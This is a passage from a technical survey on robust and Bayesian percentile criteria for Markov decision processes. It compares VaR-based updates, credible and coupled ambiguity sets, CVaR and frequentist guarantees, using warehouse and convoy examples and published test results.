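The Quickselect algorithm finds a quantile without fully sorting the list, in time proportional to M on average. One round therefore takes on the order of S²AM operations, M times as many as ordinary value iteration. With 50 states, five actions and 1,000 draws, this is about 12.5 million multiplications. The number of rounds is at most log(r_max/(ε(1 − γ)))/log(1/γ), rounded up, where r_max is the largest absolute reward. If r_max is 1, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, then 44 rounds are enough. A robust update with an L1 ball takes less computation because the planner only needs to sort the next-state values, but either computation is small for a problem of this size.

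The number of draws is a more serious constraint. According to Lobo and colleagues, estimating a quantile to within a small error ε with confidence 1 − ζ takes about

M = ln(2/ζ) / (2η²ε²)

draws, where η is the posterior density at the quantile. For the expected next value of a standard order at low stock, the posterior standard deviation is 1.15. Under a normal approximation, an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 23,000 draws at α = 0.05 and more than 21 million at α = 0.001.

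The formula is very cautious in the tail because its proof uses an inequality that holds for all quantiles at once. The usual standard error of a single quantile gives about 2,300 and 45,000 draws instead. These figures apply to one update, and quantile errors can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) in the value function. When γ is 0.9, estimating the floor to the same precision could therefore take a hundred times as many draws.

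With fewer than 1/α posterior draws, the estimated α-quantile is the lowest draw. If a planner divides δ = 0.05 equally among 50 uncertain states, α is 0.001, so this happens with fewer than 1,000 draws.

### The normal formula

For a normal posterior, the closed form of the VaR replaces the draws. With w for the vector of rewards plus discounted next-state values, the update becomes

(Tv)(s) = max over a of [ p̄·w − z √(wᵀΣw) ]

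where z is the 1 − α quantile of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.2, this gives about 13.9 for the standard order, close to the 13.88 from the five draws. If the posterior is not normal but its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with covariance Σ, Lobo and colleagues show that replacing z with √(2 ln(1/α)) gives a value no higher than the quantile. At α = 0.05, this raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.45, which is also the radius of the credible ellipsoid for three states. At α = 0.001, the increase is smaller, from 3.09 to 3.72.

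When applied to real transition probabilities, the normal formula can break the first step of the convergence proof, because raising a next state's value can lower the floor. Under the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, the third probability has mean 0.048 and standard deviation 0.045. If all three next states have value 0, the formula gives a floor of 0. If the third state's value rises to 1, the floor at α = 0.05 falls to 0.048 − 1.645 × 0.045, or about −0.027, which is below every possible outcome.

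This happens because a normal distribution allows negative probabilities. The problem fades as data accumulate, except for transitions whose true probability is zero. With a small log, a planner should compute the quantile from posterior draws or at least check that the updates converge.

### The half-space behind the quantile

The VaR method solves a robust MDP without constructing it. For each state and action, the ambiguity set of this MDP consists of all probability vectors p with p·v̂ ≥ VaR_α[p̃·v̂]. These sets are fixed once v̂ is known, and the minimum of p·v̂ over each set is the quantile VaR_α[p̃·v̂]. Therefore v̂ satisfies the robust Bellman equation for these sets. That equation has only one solution, so v̂ is the robust value function and π̂ is an optimal robust policy.

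Lobo and colleagues describe the implicit sets as smaller than credible regions. This is correct for the ellipsoid that serves every value vector when data are plentiful, but it need not be for the half-space, if size means volume. For a standard order at low stock, the half-space at α = 0.05 contains every vector whose expected next value is at least 13.9. This is about 70% of all probability vectors, including the one that always leads to full stock. The 95% L1 ball contains only about 45% of them, but it allows an expected next value as low as 12.9. The half-space gives the higher floor because it extends less far in the direction that lowers the expected value of v̂, and its extent in other directions does not affect the floor.

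RSVF uses the half-space on the other side of the same boundary, and its ball must reach that half-space for the lower bound to be safe. The VaR set stops at the boundary, so its worst case is the highest value that is still safe.

### Bounds on the lost return

The VaR floor ρ̂ can still be lower than the best value of the percentile criterion, y*. With w now computed from v̂, Lobo and colleagues prove that for δ below one half

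y* − ρ̂ ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × max over s, a of ( VaR_{1 − (1 − δ)/S}[p̃·w] − VaR_{δ/S}[p̃·w] )

The lost return is at most the largest gap between a high and a low posterior quantile of the one-step value at any state and action, added up over all future periods. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, these are the 98.1% and 0.1% quantiles.

The proof uses the best policy under the percentile criterion. At each state, the expected one-step value of that policy's action exceeds the high quantile with probability at most (1 − δ)/S. So with probability at least δ, no state's value exceeds its quantile, and the policy's return is then above ρ̂ by no more than the bound. Since the return must exceed any level below y* with probability at least 1 − δ, y* is also above ρ̂ by no more than the bound, leaving ties aside.

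When only one state is uncertain, both quantiles are at level δ and the bound is zero, so the method solves the percentile criterion exactly, as in the donor example. For the three-level warehouse at δ = 0.05, the normal approximation gives a bound of about 27 if the other pairs are no more uncertain than the standard order at low stock. The bound for the L1 ball was 52. Both are too large to be useful when the values range from 10 to 20.

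The asymptotic version shows how the loss shrinks with data. Let N be the number of observations, which must grow at every state-action pair, and let σ/√N be the largest posterior standard deviation of the one-step value. Then, as N grows,

lim √N (y* − ρ̂) ≤ 2zσ/(1 − γ) ≤ √(8 ln(S/δ)) σ/(1 − γ)

with z now the 1 − δ/S quantile of the standard normal distribution. Four times as much data halves the bound. The number of states appears only inside a logarithm, so for the same σ, going from 50 to 1,000 states raises the last expression by about 20%. The radius of a credible ellipsoid grows roughly with √S instead.

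A bound can easily lose this advantage. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes a related Bellman equation, with a risk measure over the posterior, and bounds the error by the L1 distance between the posterior's transition vectors and the true ones. That distance includes errors in every direction, even those that don't affect the value.

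### Tests on four problems

Behzadian and colleagues reported only the floors that their sets produced, which don't show whether the policies improved. Lobo and colleagues tested the policies directly. For each problem, they simulated one log, formed a posterior with Dirichlet priors, and drew separate training and test models from it. Each method computed a policy from the training models. The policy's score was the δ-quantile of its return over the test models, which estimates the highest valid floor for that policy.

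RiverSwim has five states in this version, inventory management has 30, and the pest population problem has 50. The population problem appears twice, with different numbers of draws. Each training set had 80 models, except that the version of the population problem with more draws had 800. The test sets had 700 models for RiverSwim, 200 for inventory management, and 100 and 1,000 for the two versions of the population problem.

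The nine methods were the posterior quantile, its normal formula, unweighted and weighted credible regions in the L1 and L∞ norms, two Hoeffding sets, and a soft-robust method. The weighted sets are those of Behzadian and colleagues. The soft-robust method maximizes the mean return over the posterior and gives no floor of its own. The experiments did not include RSVF. These are the mean scores at δ = 0.05:

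| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior quantile | 68.54 | 457.95 | −3,102.48 | −4,576.87 |
| Normal formula | 67.27 | 452.78 | −4,005.53 | −4,570.17 |
| Credible region, L1 | 67.27 | 369.67 | −5,614.95 | −6,013.21 |
| Credible region, L∞ | 67.27 | 199.41 | −7,908.92 | −9,033.70 |
| Weighted region, L1 | 67.90 | 454.10 | −5,290.38 | −5,408.01 |
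| Weighted region, L∞ | 67.27 | 199.40 | −7,712.43 | −8,377.64 |
| Soft-robust | 61.79 | 460.60 | −3,647.18 | −6,932.86 |
| Hoeffding | 51.52 | 0.00 | −8,647.70 | −9,127.14 |
| Optimized Hoeffding | 50.76 | 0.00 | −8,640.48 | −9,163.64 |

On the inventory problem, the quantile policy scored 24% higher than the policy from the unweighted L1 region, but the policy from the weighted L1 region came within 1% of the quantile policy. On the larger population problem, the quantile policy's loss was 24% lower than with the unweighted region and 15% lower than with the weighted region. On RiverSwim, the quantile policy and those from all the credible regions performed almost equally.

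The reported 95% intervals are narrow for the quantile policy on most problems, for example ±0.74 on inventory and ±147 on the larger population problem. But each training set was a random 80% of one pool of draws, all based on a single log, so the sets overlap heavily. The intervals therefore measure sensitivity to the choice of draws, not how the ranking would vary across logs. The test models also come from the same posterior, so a bad prior would not show up in the scores.

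The ranking changed when the planner tolerated more failure:

| Problem | δ | Posterior quantile | Normal formula | Weighted L1 | Soft-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.15 | 83.51 | 92.32 | 82.04 | 115.33 |
| RiverSwim | 0.3 | 100.27 | 123.78 | 108.90 | 165.15 |
| Inventory | 0.15 | 474.98 | 472.49 | 470.39 | 477.81 |
| Inventory | 0.3 | 483.08 | 482.92 | 481.07 | 484.53 |
| Population, small | 0.15 | −1,877.66 | −2,271.13 | −3,286.26 | −2,052.83 |
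| Population, small | 0.3 | −1,117.57 | −1,514.44 | −2,251.96 | −692.08 |
| Population | 0.15 | −3,338.26 | −3,140.68 | −4,257.33 | −3,869.46 |
| Population | 0.3 | −1,850.26 | −1,785.27 | −2,492.59 | −1,565.09 |

All the scores rise with δ, but a higher quantile of the same returns is a higher number even if the policy is no better, so the policies should be compared within each row. The soft-robust policy had the best score on one problem at δ = 0.05, two at 0.15 and all four at 0.3. Lobo and colleagues acknowledge its lead at 0.3 on only RiverSwim and the population problem, and they do not mention its clear lead on RiverSwim at 0.15.

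They suggest that maximizing the mean works well when the planner needs less robustness. This is plausible because the 30% quantile of a normal distribution is only half a standard deviation below the mean, compared with 1.6 for the 5% quantile. The union bound may also contribute. If the VaR method divides δ among 50 states, raising δ from 0.05 to 0.3 raises α only from 0.001 to 0.006. The normal multiplier then falls only from 3.1 to 2.5, so the method remains almost as pessimistic even though the target has moved much closer to the mean.

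Lobo and colleagues do not state whether their policies used α = δ or α = δ/S. With α = δ, the fixed point has not been proven to be a 95% lower bound on the whole return. With α = δ/S, 80 draws are too few. In the inventory problem, the quantile would be the lowest draw, which has on average 1.2% of the posterior below it, not the target 0.17%. The scores are still valid because they depend only on how each policy performed on the test models.

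### Higher floors and better policies

With the same draws and the same α, the VaR floor is never lower than the floor from a credible region, but the quantile policy is not guaranteed to perform better. On RiverSwim at δ = 0.3, the policies from both L1 regions scored 108.90, while the quantile policy scored 100.27. The intervals, about ±21 and ±17 respectively, overlap, so the region policies may not be better, but the scores show no gain from the higher floor.

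At δ = 0.05 on the same problem, the normal formula and three of the four credible regions all scored 67.27, with intervals of zero width. They probably found the same policy, or equally good ones, although their floors generally differ. Behzadian and colleagues reported that weights more than halved the loss on their six-state version of RiverSwim. If the two versions behave alike, most of that gain came from a more accurate floor for a similar policy rather than from a higher return.

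On the inventory problem at δ = 0.05, the soft-robust method produced the policy with the highest 5% quantile, though it gives no floor. A planner can still obtain a floor for such a policy by evaluating it on fresh posterior draws, as Lobo and colleagues did for the test scores. The same step usually raises the VaR method's floor, because the quantile of π̂'s actual return is usually higher than ρ̂. A planner with enough draws can therefore compute several candidate policies, compare them on one set of draws, and estimate the best one's floor on another. The second set is needed because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

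### Larger problems and learning while acting

Lobo and colleagues also outline a version for problems with too many states to store in a table. A neural network estimates the value of each action, and training reduces the squared difference between its estimate and the quantile update. They report no experiments with this version. Their printed formula mistakenly takes the maximum over next actions outside the average over next states, which would force the planner to choose the same next action wherever the process goes. The maximum should be inside the average so that each next state has its own best action.

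Song and colleagues apply the quantile update to a planner who keeps collecting data. An action with few observations has a wide posterior and therefore a low value at a low quantile. A planner who always uses a low quantile can therefore avoid that action and never learn whether it is good. Using a quantile above the median makes the planner favor uncertain actions. Song and colleagues show that the difference between the quantile value and the true value is asymptotically normal. On average, low quantiles underestimate the true value and high ones overestimate it, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

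The algorithm starts with low quantiles and raises them as data accumulate, especially for actions with few observations. It divides the process into intervals of random length. At the start of each interval, it updates the posterior and the quantile levels and solves the quantile MDP. It follows the resulting policy until the next interval. Over T interactions, the expected total shortfall, averaged over the prior, grows no faster than √T up to logarithmic factors, whether the benchmark is the best policy in the true environment or the best robust value.

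Song and colleagues report strong performance both in an environment that requires sustained exploration and in one where exploratory mistakes are costly, but their method gives up a fixed confidence level to achieve this. Once the quantile rises above the median, the computed value is no longer a lower bound, so the method is better suited to a planner who can recover from a bad period than to one who must commit to a policy from a single log.

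## How much conservatism remains after fitting?

Using the posterior quantile at every state gives the highest floor on the return that separate guarantees at each state can support, but the percentile criterion usually allows a much higher one. Fitting the set to the value function leaves two causes of this gap in place. The planner still splits the failure probability δ among the states, so each state uses a far more extreme quantile than the return requires. It also combines these quantiles as if a single model had unfavorable transition probabilities at every state.

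### A chain of 25 states

Suppose a relief convoy makes 25 stops in a fixed order and either delivers a load or fails to at each one. The delivery probabilities are uncertain, with independent and approximately normal posteriors, and the expected reward at each stop has a posterior standard deviation of 1. Without discounting, the expected return is the sum of these 25 independent terms, so its posterior standard deviation is √25 = 5. Its true 5% floor is 1.645 × 5 = 8.2 units below the mean.

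The quantile method sets α = 0.05/25 = 0.002 at each stop. The normal multiplier at that level is 2.88, so the method subtracts 2.88 × 25 = 72 units, almost nine times as much. Under the normal model, the return falls below this floor with probability less than 10⁻⁴⁵, although the planner was willing to accept 5%.

Most of the excess comes from taking the worst case separately at each stop. This requires every floor to hold, even though a good result at one stop could offset a poor one at another. Even with α = 0.05 at every stop, the method would subtract 1.645 × 25 = 41 units, five times the correct amount. Splitting the failure probability across the stops multiplies this by another 1.75. A sharper inequality than the union bound would hardly reduce the excess, because that bound is nearly tight when the stops are independent.

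The remaining loss can exceed the gain from fitting. The table shows how far below the mean each floor lies when a stop has 2, 11 or 51 possible outcomes and the standard deviation of its expected reward stays at 1.

| Outcomes per stop | Credible ellipsoid at each stop | Quantile at each stop | True 5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 72 | 8.2 |
| 11 | 132 | 72 | 8.2 |
| 51 | 229 | 72 | 8.2 |

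With 11 outcomes, fitting removes 60 units of conservatism and leaves 64. With 51 outcomes, it removes more than half, but the floor is still nearly nine times as far from the mean as it needs to be. Conservatism of this kind could explain why RSVF had no violations in full MDPs, but other causes could too.

The slack can also lead to a worse policy, and evaluating that policy more accurately would not fix this. Suppose that each stop offers a familiar route with a known expected reward and a new route that is 1 unit better on average, with a posterior standard deviation of 1. The quantile method assigns the new route a value of 1 − 2.88 = −1.88 relative to the familiar one, so its policy takes the familiar route everywhere. Taking the new route everywhere would raise the mean by 25 units and the 5% floor by 25 − 8.2 = 16.8.

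### When errors offset each other

The chain is an extreme case because all its states contribute equally and their errors are independent. For a fixed policy in a general MDP, the expansion used for Delage and Mannor's approximation gives, to first order,

error in the return ≈ Σ u(s) e(s)

Here u(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and e(s) is the error in the discounted expected next value there. If the errors are independent with standard deviations σ(s), the return has standard deviation √(Σ u(s)²σ(s)²). Taking the worst case separately in each state instead adds up the terms u(s)σ(s). This sum equals the standard deviation when a single state accounts for all the uncertainty, and is √S times as large when all S states contribute equally. Repeated visits to the same state do not reduce the risk, because the same error recurs each time.

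Correlation between states also affects how much conservatism remains. If all 25 errors in the chain were identical, the return's standard deviation would be 25 and its true floor would lie 41 units below the mean. The separate worst cases would then be realistic, and only the factor of 1.75 would remain. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of states, the true floor would lie about 20 units below the mean, and the quantile method would subtract 3.6 times as much as it should.

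The literature's terminology can obscure this. For example, *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes rectangular sets as treating uncertainty as independent across states. "Independent" here means that the opponent chooses separately at each state, whereas statistical independence makes a bad outcome at every state extremely unlikely. Lobo and colleagues call the neglect of correlations the main limitation of their quantile method. In the chain, however, the method's floor is closer to the truth when the errors are positively correlated than when they are independent.

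A planner could use a less extreme quantile at each state. In the chain, α = 0.37 would give exactly the right floor. No general rule gives this value in advance, but the planner can try several values of α and check the chosen policy on fresh posterior draws, as before. With 1,000 fresh draws, the 34th-lowest return is below the policy's true 5% quantile with about 99% confidence. This check corrects the reported floor, but the planner still has to find a good policy.

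### Sets that couple states

An ambiguity set can also exclude models in which every error is large at once. An ellipsoid around all 25 errors, with 95% joint coverage, has a radius of 6.14 standard deviations. Its worst case spreads the errors evenly over the stops and lies 6.14 × 5 = 31 units below the mean. This is less than half of 72 but still almost four times the true distance, because the ellipsoid covers every direction while the return depends on only one. A set that couples the states therefore still has to be fitted to the quantity of interest.

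*Dual Formulation* notes that the smallest s-rectangular set around a coupled one can be exponentially larger in volume, like a cube around a sphere. In 25 dimensions, the cube has about 35 billion times the volume of the sphere. The convoy's return, however, depends on how far each set extends in the direction that lowers the total, and in that direction the ratio is only 5.

Coupling actions within one state does not address this problem. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets that limit the total deviation over all actions in a state. Its algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. The optimal policy may have to randomize, because an adversary can apply the entire allowed deviation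 to an action that the policy always takes. If each state has only one action, as in the original chain, the set is the same as a fully rectangular one, so coupling gives no improvement.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a model in which "lightning does not strike twice". The opponent may depart from a nominal model at most k times along a trajectory. Grand-Clément's 2026 lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show how to solve it by adding the number j of past departures to the state. With p̂ for the nominal transition vector, the value for j < k is

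v(s, j) = max over a of min{ r(s, a) + γ p̂·v(·, j), min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ p·v(·, j + 1) ] }

When j reaches k, only the nominal term remains. The value table is k + 1 times as large, so the problem stays tractable. The optimal policy depends on j, so the planner must know when the opponent has departed from the nominal model. This is a strong assumption, because a warehouse manager who finds the shelves empty usually cannot tell a changed probability from bad luck. In later work, Mannor and colleagues generalized the idea to k-rectangular sets, in which past choices can leave only a limited number of sets of remaining choices. Dynamic programming again works once the state records which set remains.

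With k = 3 and a maximum error of 2.88 at each affected stop, the convoy's floor would be only 8.6 units below the mean. This is close to the true floor's 8.2, but only by coincidence. Under a continuous posterior, the true transition probabilities differ from the nominal ones at every stop, so a set that allows only three departures has zero posterior probability. To give the set 95% coverage, the planner could allow errors of up to 1.645 at every stop and up to 3.22 at any three. That floor would be about 46 units below the mean, which is better than 72 but still far from 8.2.

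The factor model, which Goyal and Grand-Clément studied, couples states through shared causes. Each transition vector is a known mixture of r uncertain distributions, called factors:

p(s, a) = Σ u(s, a, i) wᵢ

The weights u(s, a, i) are known, and each factor wᵢ varies within its own set. For the warehouse, one factor might describe restocking by a regular supplier and another restocking through donations. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the planner can compute an optimal policy efficiently. But Grand-Clément proves that in this case the worst-case return is the same as for the smallest fully rectangular set that contains the factor set. For any value vector, the opponent does best by choosing each factor to give the lowest expected value. This choice is the worst one at every state simultaneously, so the coupling never forces the opponent to make a trade-off.

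The factor model can still reduce the loss from splitting δ. With 50 states and five factors, the planner needs to cover only five uncertain vectors, so the failure allowance for each rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and the normal multiplier falls from 3.09 to 2.33. Data from several states may also help estimate the same factor.

If rewards depend on the next state, the computational advantage can disappear even with one factor. Grand-Clément shows that evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard, and that the best policy may have to use past observations. In a two-state example with γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy has a worst-case return of −3.33. A policy that estimates the unknown probability from an early transition raises this to −2.66.

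More general coupling arises when the same unknown quantity affects transitions from several states, which *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives as an example of a non-rectangular set. *Dual Formulation* develops policy evaluation for coupled sets defined by an Lp norm, such as the L1 norm or ordinary distance. One can view such a ball as a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the radius among states. For the convoy's ellipsoid, the worst division allows an error of 1.23 at every stop, which again gives 31. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies long-run average rewards and notes that nonlinear dependence on shared parameters generally falls outside the factor model too. According to the paper, it is generally unclear whether the robust value in such problems has a tractable dynamic programming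 form.

These works start from a given ambiguity set, and none appears to derive a percentile guarantee directly from posterior samples. A planner could size a coupled or s-rectangular set to contain 95% of the posterior, and the usual coverage argument would give a valid lower bound on the policy's return. The bound would still be conservative because it relies on a credible region, and finding the best policy would remain hard for most coupled sets.

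### Optimizing over posterior draws

A planner can avoid separate worst cases by evaluating each policy on complete models drawn from the posterior. A multi-model MDP does this by maximizing the mean return over a finite set of models. Steimle and colleagues developed exact integer programs for this problem and a faster approximation, Weight-Select-Update (WSU), which works backward from the last period. In each state, WSU averages each action's value over the models, using their posterior weights, and selects the action with the highest average.

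Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, point out that these weights ignore the evidence that reaching a state gives about which model is true. Suppose two warehouse models are equally likely, and stock runs out with probability 0.1 under the first and 0.4 under the second. Once the warehouse is empty, the second model has an 80% probability. Suppose a standard order is then worth 10 under the first model and 4 under the second, while an emergency purchase is worth 6 under both. WSU still weights the models equally, so it values the standard order at 7 and selects it. With the correct weights, the standard order is worth only 5.2, so the emergency purchase is better.

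Su and Petrik's algorithm, CADP, computes for each model m, period t and state s the joint probability b(t, m, s) that m is the true model and the process is in s at time t under the current policy. It then improves the policy one period at a time, choosing in each state the action that maximizes b(t, m, s) times the action's value under m, summed over models. No change lowers the mean return, and the policy eventually reaches a local maximum. The problem is NP-hard, so this may not be the best policy, but CADP never does worse than WSU. Su and Petrik report that on several benchmarks it also substantially outperformed existing methods, including ones whose policies use the whole history.

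Maximizing the mean sets no floor on the return and can take too much risk. If the convoy's new route were 0.1 units better per stop on average, a mean-maximizing planner would choose it everywhere, raising the mean by 2.5 units but lowering the 5% floor by 5.7. The percentile criterion selects the new route only when its average advantage exceeds 0.33 units per stop, and the quantile method only when it exceeds 2.88. In this chain, maximizing the mean can lose at most 8.2 units of guaranteed return, compared with almost 64 for the quantile method. This may help explain why the mean-maximizing soft-robust policy did so well in Lobo and colleagues' tests.

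### Averages and tails of the posterior return

Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) is another criterion between the mean and the worst case. At level δ, it is the mean return over the worst δ share of models. It is never higher than the VaR at the same level, so the CVaR of the whole return is also a valid floor with probability at least 1 − δ. In the convoy chain, the 5% CVaR is 10.3 units below the mean and only about two units below the VaR.

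Although CVaR gives a lower number, it accounts for the size of a shortfall. Policy A from the first section returned 10 under 90% of models and 2 under the rest, while policy B always returned 7. At δ = 0.2, A ranks higher by VaR, but its CVaR is only 6, so B ranks higher by CVaR. If A's bad return were −100, its CVaR would fall to −45.

Some soft-robust methods combine the mean with a tail measure such as CVaR. The combined score is not generally a floor, although the CVaR of the chosen policy is. According to Su and Petrik, virtually all such criteria lead to intractable optimization problems. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a coherent risk measure, such as CVaR, to a policy's overall performance across the posterior. Each evaluation uses the same model throughout, which avoids taking a separate worst case at each state.

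Lobo and colleagues suggest using CVaR in the Bellman update instead. This can reduce the loss from splitting δ, because the CVaR of a sum is at least the sum of the CVaRs. The same is not always true of VaR, as in the two-depot example. In the convoy chain, adding the 5% CVaRs of the 25 stops gives a valid 95% floor without dividing the 5% among them. This floor is 2.06 × 25 = 52 units below the mean, compared with 72 for the quantile method. The argument requires each state's contribution to have a fixed weight. In a general MDP, uncertain transitions also change how often the process visits each state, so applying CVaR at level δ in every update is not guaranteed to give a valid floor.

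Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, apply a risk measure such as CVaR repeatedly while the planner learns. The policy depends on the current state and the current posterior. *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the recursion. At each stage, the planner applies the risk measure under the current posterior to the immediate cost plus the future value, then updates the posterior with the observed outcome.

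The result is a risk-adjusted value of an adaptive policy. Because the method applies the risk measure at every stage, this value does not by itself give the probability that the total return will exceed a floor. Learning can reduce caution in later stages, but in the convoy chain, deliveries at one stop provide no information about the next, so repeated 5% CVaRs would again subtract 52 units. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) extends this approach by applying risk measures to the randomness of outcomes as well as to uncertainty about the model.

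### Posterior-informed sets for one-stage problems

A Bayesian ambiguity set doesn't have to be a credible region. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) defines two alternatives for problems with a single decision. The first contains every outcome distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior predictive distribution is at most ε. The posterior predictive is the average of the outcome distributions under the posterior. The second contains every distribution whose divergence from the candidate models, averaged over the posterior, is at most ε.

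For the warehouse's Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior, the first set is a ball around the posterior mean, (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). The second reduces to a ball around (0.30, 0.22, 0.48), with about 0.08 subtracted from ε because the candidate models differ, and it is empty if ε is below 0.08. With next-state values of 10, 15 and 20 and ε = 0.1, the worst expected value is 13.8 in the first set and 15.0 in the second. The same ε can therefore give very different levels of caution, and neither set has a stated percentile. To first order, the first set would match the normal 95% floor if ε were 1.645²/(2 × 14), or about 0.097.

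Dellaporta and colleagues designed their sets for planners who doubt the family of models as well as its parameters. These sets can contain distributions outside the family, whereas Gupta's contain only members of it. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shapiro, Zhou and Lin, 2023) had addressed the same concern by placing a set around each candidate model, finding the worst case in each, and averaging the results over the posterior. When the sets are small, this approximately penalizes the mean by a multiple of the standard deviation. Dellaporta and colleagues instead solve for one worst distribution, which avoids the nested calculation. In a stock-ordering problem, their method gave better combinations of mean and variance when the planner used few samples. In a portfolio problem, it was faster and about as robust.

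These results concern a single decision, so they do not show how the sets would perform in an MDP. If a planner used one of these sets separately at every state, the opponent could still choose the worst distribution at all 25 stops. In the chain, matching the 5% quantile at each stop would put the floor 41 units below the mean, even before any adjustment for joint coverage.

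## When does the fitted guarantee fail?

Fitting removes slack from a floor, but that slack also protects against errors the theory leaves out. If a credible region gives a floor that holds with 99.9% posterior probability, a moderately wrong posterior may do no harm. A floor that holds with exactly 95% posterior probability lacks this margin, so it can fail if the posterior is wrong, the planner has too few draws from it, or someone changes the policy. Even a floor that does hold with 95% probability does not limit the losses in the other 5% of cases.

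### A wrong prior or model

The 95% posterior probability behind a floor matches a long-run frequency exactly in one situation, when the true model is drawn from the planner's own prior and the log is then generated from that model. The overall failure rate is then the average of the posterior failure probability over all possible logs, so it is at most δ. The single-state simulation by Petrik and Russell had this design, so its 5% failure rate could not have revealed a bad prior.

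A real warehouse has one fixed set of probabilities. Suppose it ends a period empty with probability 0.3, and the agency borrows a Beta(2, 18) prior from a better-supplied warehouse, where that probability averaged 0.1. After three empty periods in ten, the posterior is Beta(5, 25). The 95% floor on the probability of having stock is then 0.71, compared with 0.47 under the uniform prior. The true probability of having stock is 0.70, so the floor is too high. The table shows how often the floor is too high over repeated logs from the same warehouse.

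| Periods in the log | Share of logs in which the 95% floor is too high |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

With the uniform prior and ten periods, the rate is 3%. Under the borrowed prior, a credible region helps only a little because it comes from the same misleading posterior. The central 95% interval still gives a floor that is too high in 38% of ten-period logs.

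The rate in the table approaches 5% because, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior's spread for a fixed value vector comes to match the variation of the estimate across logs. For their asymptotic results, Lobo and colleagues assume that the prior's influence vanishes and that the number of observations grows without limit at every state and action. Real logs often lack data for some state-action pairs, and the planner may then choose an action only because the prior for that action is optimistic.

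More data does not correct a wrong model. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, but conditions change only every ten periods, so each group of ten entries repeats a single outcome. The log then contains only 100 independent observations. A posterior that treats all 1,000 as independent has a standard deviation too small by a factor of √10. A margin of 1.645 of these standard deviations equals only 0.52 correct ones, so the floor fails in about 30% of logs. The failure rate is the same for a log ten times as long.

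Before using a floor, the planner can test for such errors by simulating logs from several plausible true models, including some that are unlikely under the prior, and counting how often the method's floor is too high. The planner can also compute the floor under several defensible priors and report the lowest. Neither check covers errors missing from the chosen models or priors.

Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)*, distinguishes an ambiguity radius calibrated on a posterior from one that guarantees coverage for any distribution. In simulated markets with 10, 25 and 50 assets, the posterior radius gave an out-of-sample tail risk within 3 to 7 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the best attainable. But on historical data for 25 Dow Jones stocks, equal weighting and two other simple methods earned more per unit of risk than every method in the paper's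 framework. The historical test doesn't measure how often a guarantee fails, so it doesn't show whether the calibration carries over to real markets.

### Repeated logs

Some planners want a guarantee that needs no prior and holds over repeated logs from a fixed but unknown model. Behzadian and colleagues define this frequentist criterion for two procedures, one that computes a policy from a log and one that computes a floor on that policy's return. The policy's true return must be at least the floor in a share 1 − δ of logs. The fitted argument does not establish this, because the value function and the estimated transition probabilities both depend on the log, which varies under this criterion.

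The choice of action alone can cause frequent failures. Suppose ten suppliers are equally good, and the agency has a separate 95% floor for each from independent data of equal quality. It picks the supplier with the highest floor. If any of the ten floors is too high, the highest one is too, and this happens in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of logs. When the suppliers are exactly tied, the rate stays the same however long the log is. A Bayesian with a continuous prior gives such ties zero probability, which is why the same floor can have 95% posterior probability. For a frequentist guarantee, the agency needs a 99.5% floor for each supplier.

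Errors can also enter through the next-state values. If the process can return to the low-stock state, overestimating the chance of moving from it to full stock also raises the estimated values of other states, so the error is correlated with the value vector. In the extreme case, the vector points in the direction of the error, and only a margin as large as the radius of a full confidence region is safe. The effect fades when there is a single best policy and plenty of data, because the estimated values stabilize and the remaining correlation shrinks faster than the margin.

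Behzadian and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets for the weights of a frequentist set and for its size. They then write that, in their experiment, reusing the same data "does compromise the percentile guarantees". The sentence begins with "However", which suggests that the word "not" is missing, but the preprint and the published version have the same wording. The reported experiments cannot settle the question, because they give floors for fixed datasets and no failure rates. (The two theorems on frequentist radii also print an inequality the wrong way round. As printed, a radius of zero would satisfy it. The expression on the right should be at most δ.)

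Splitting the log restores the argument. The planner uses one part to choose a policy π and a value vector v, and the other part to compute a lower confidence limit g(s) for the expected next value of v in each state, at level δ/S. Let b be the largest value of

v(s) − r(s, π(s)) − γg(s)

over all states. If every confidence limit holds, v − b/(1 − γ) is a lower bound on the policy's true value in every state. Subtracting this constant from v lowers the left side of the Bellman inequality by b/(1 − γ) and the right side by only γ times as much. The difference is b, just enough to make the inequality hold everywhere.

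Fixing v in advance can be worth the lost data. With 20 states, two actions and values from 10 to 20, the Hoeffding set from 50 observations per pair let the opponent lower the expected next value by about 4.5. When v is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the single number p·v, so the factor 2^S disappears. The margin is then 10 × √(ln(20/0.05)/(2 × 25)), or about 3.5, even though only 25 observations per pair remain for this step.

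### Too few posterior draws

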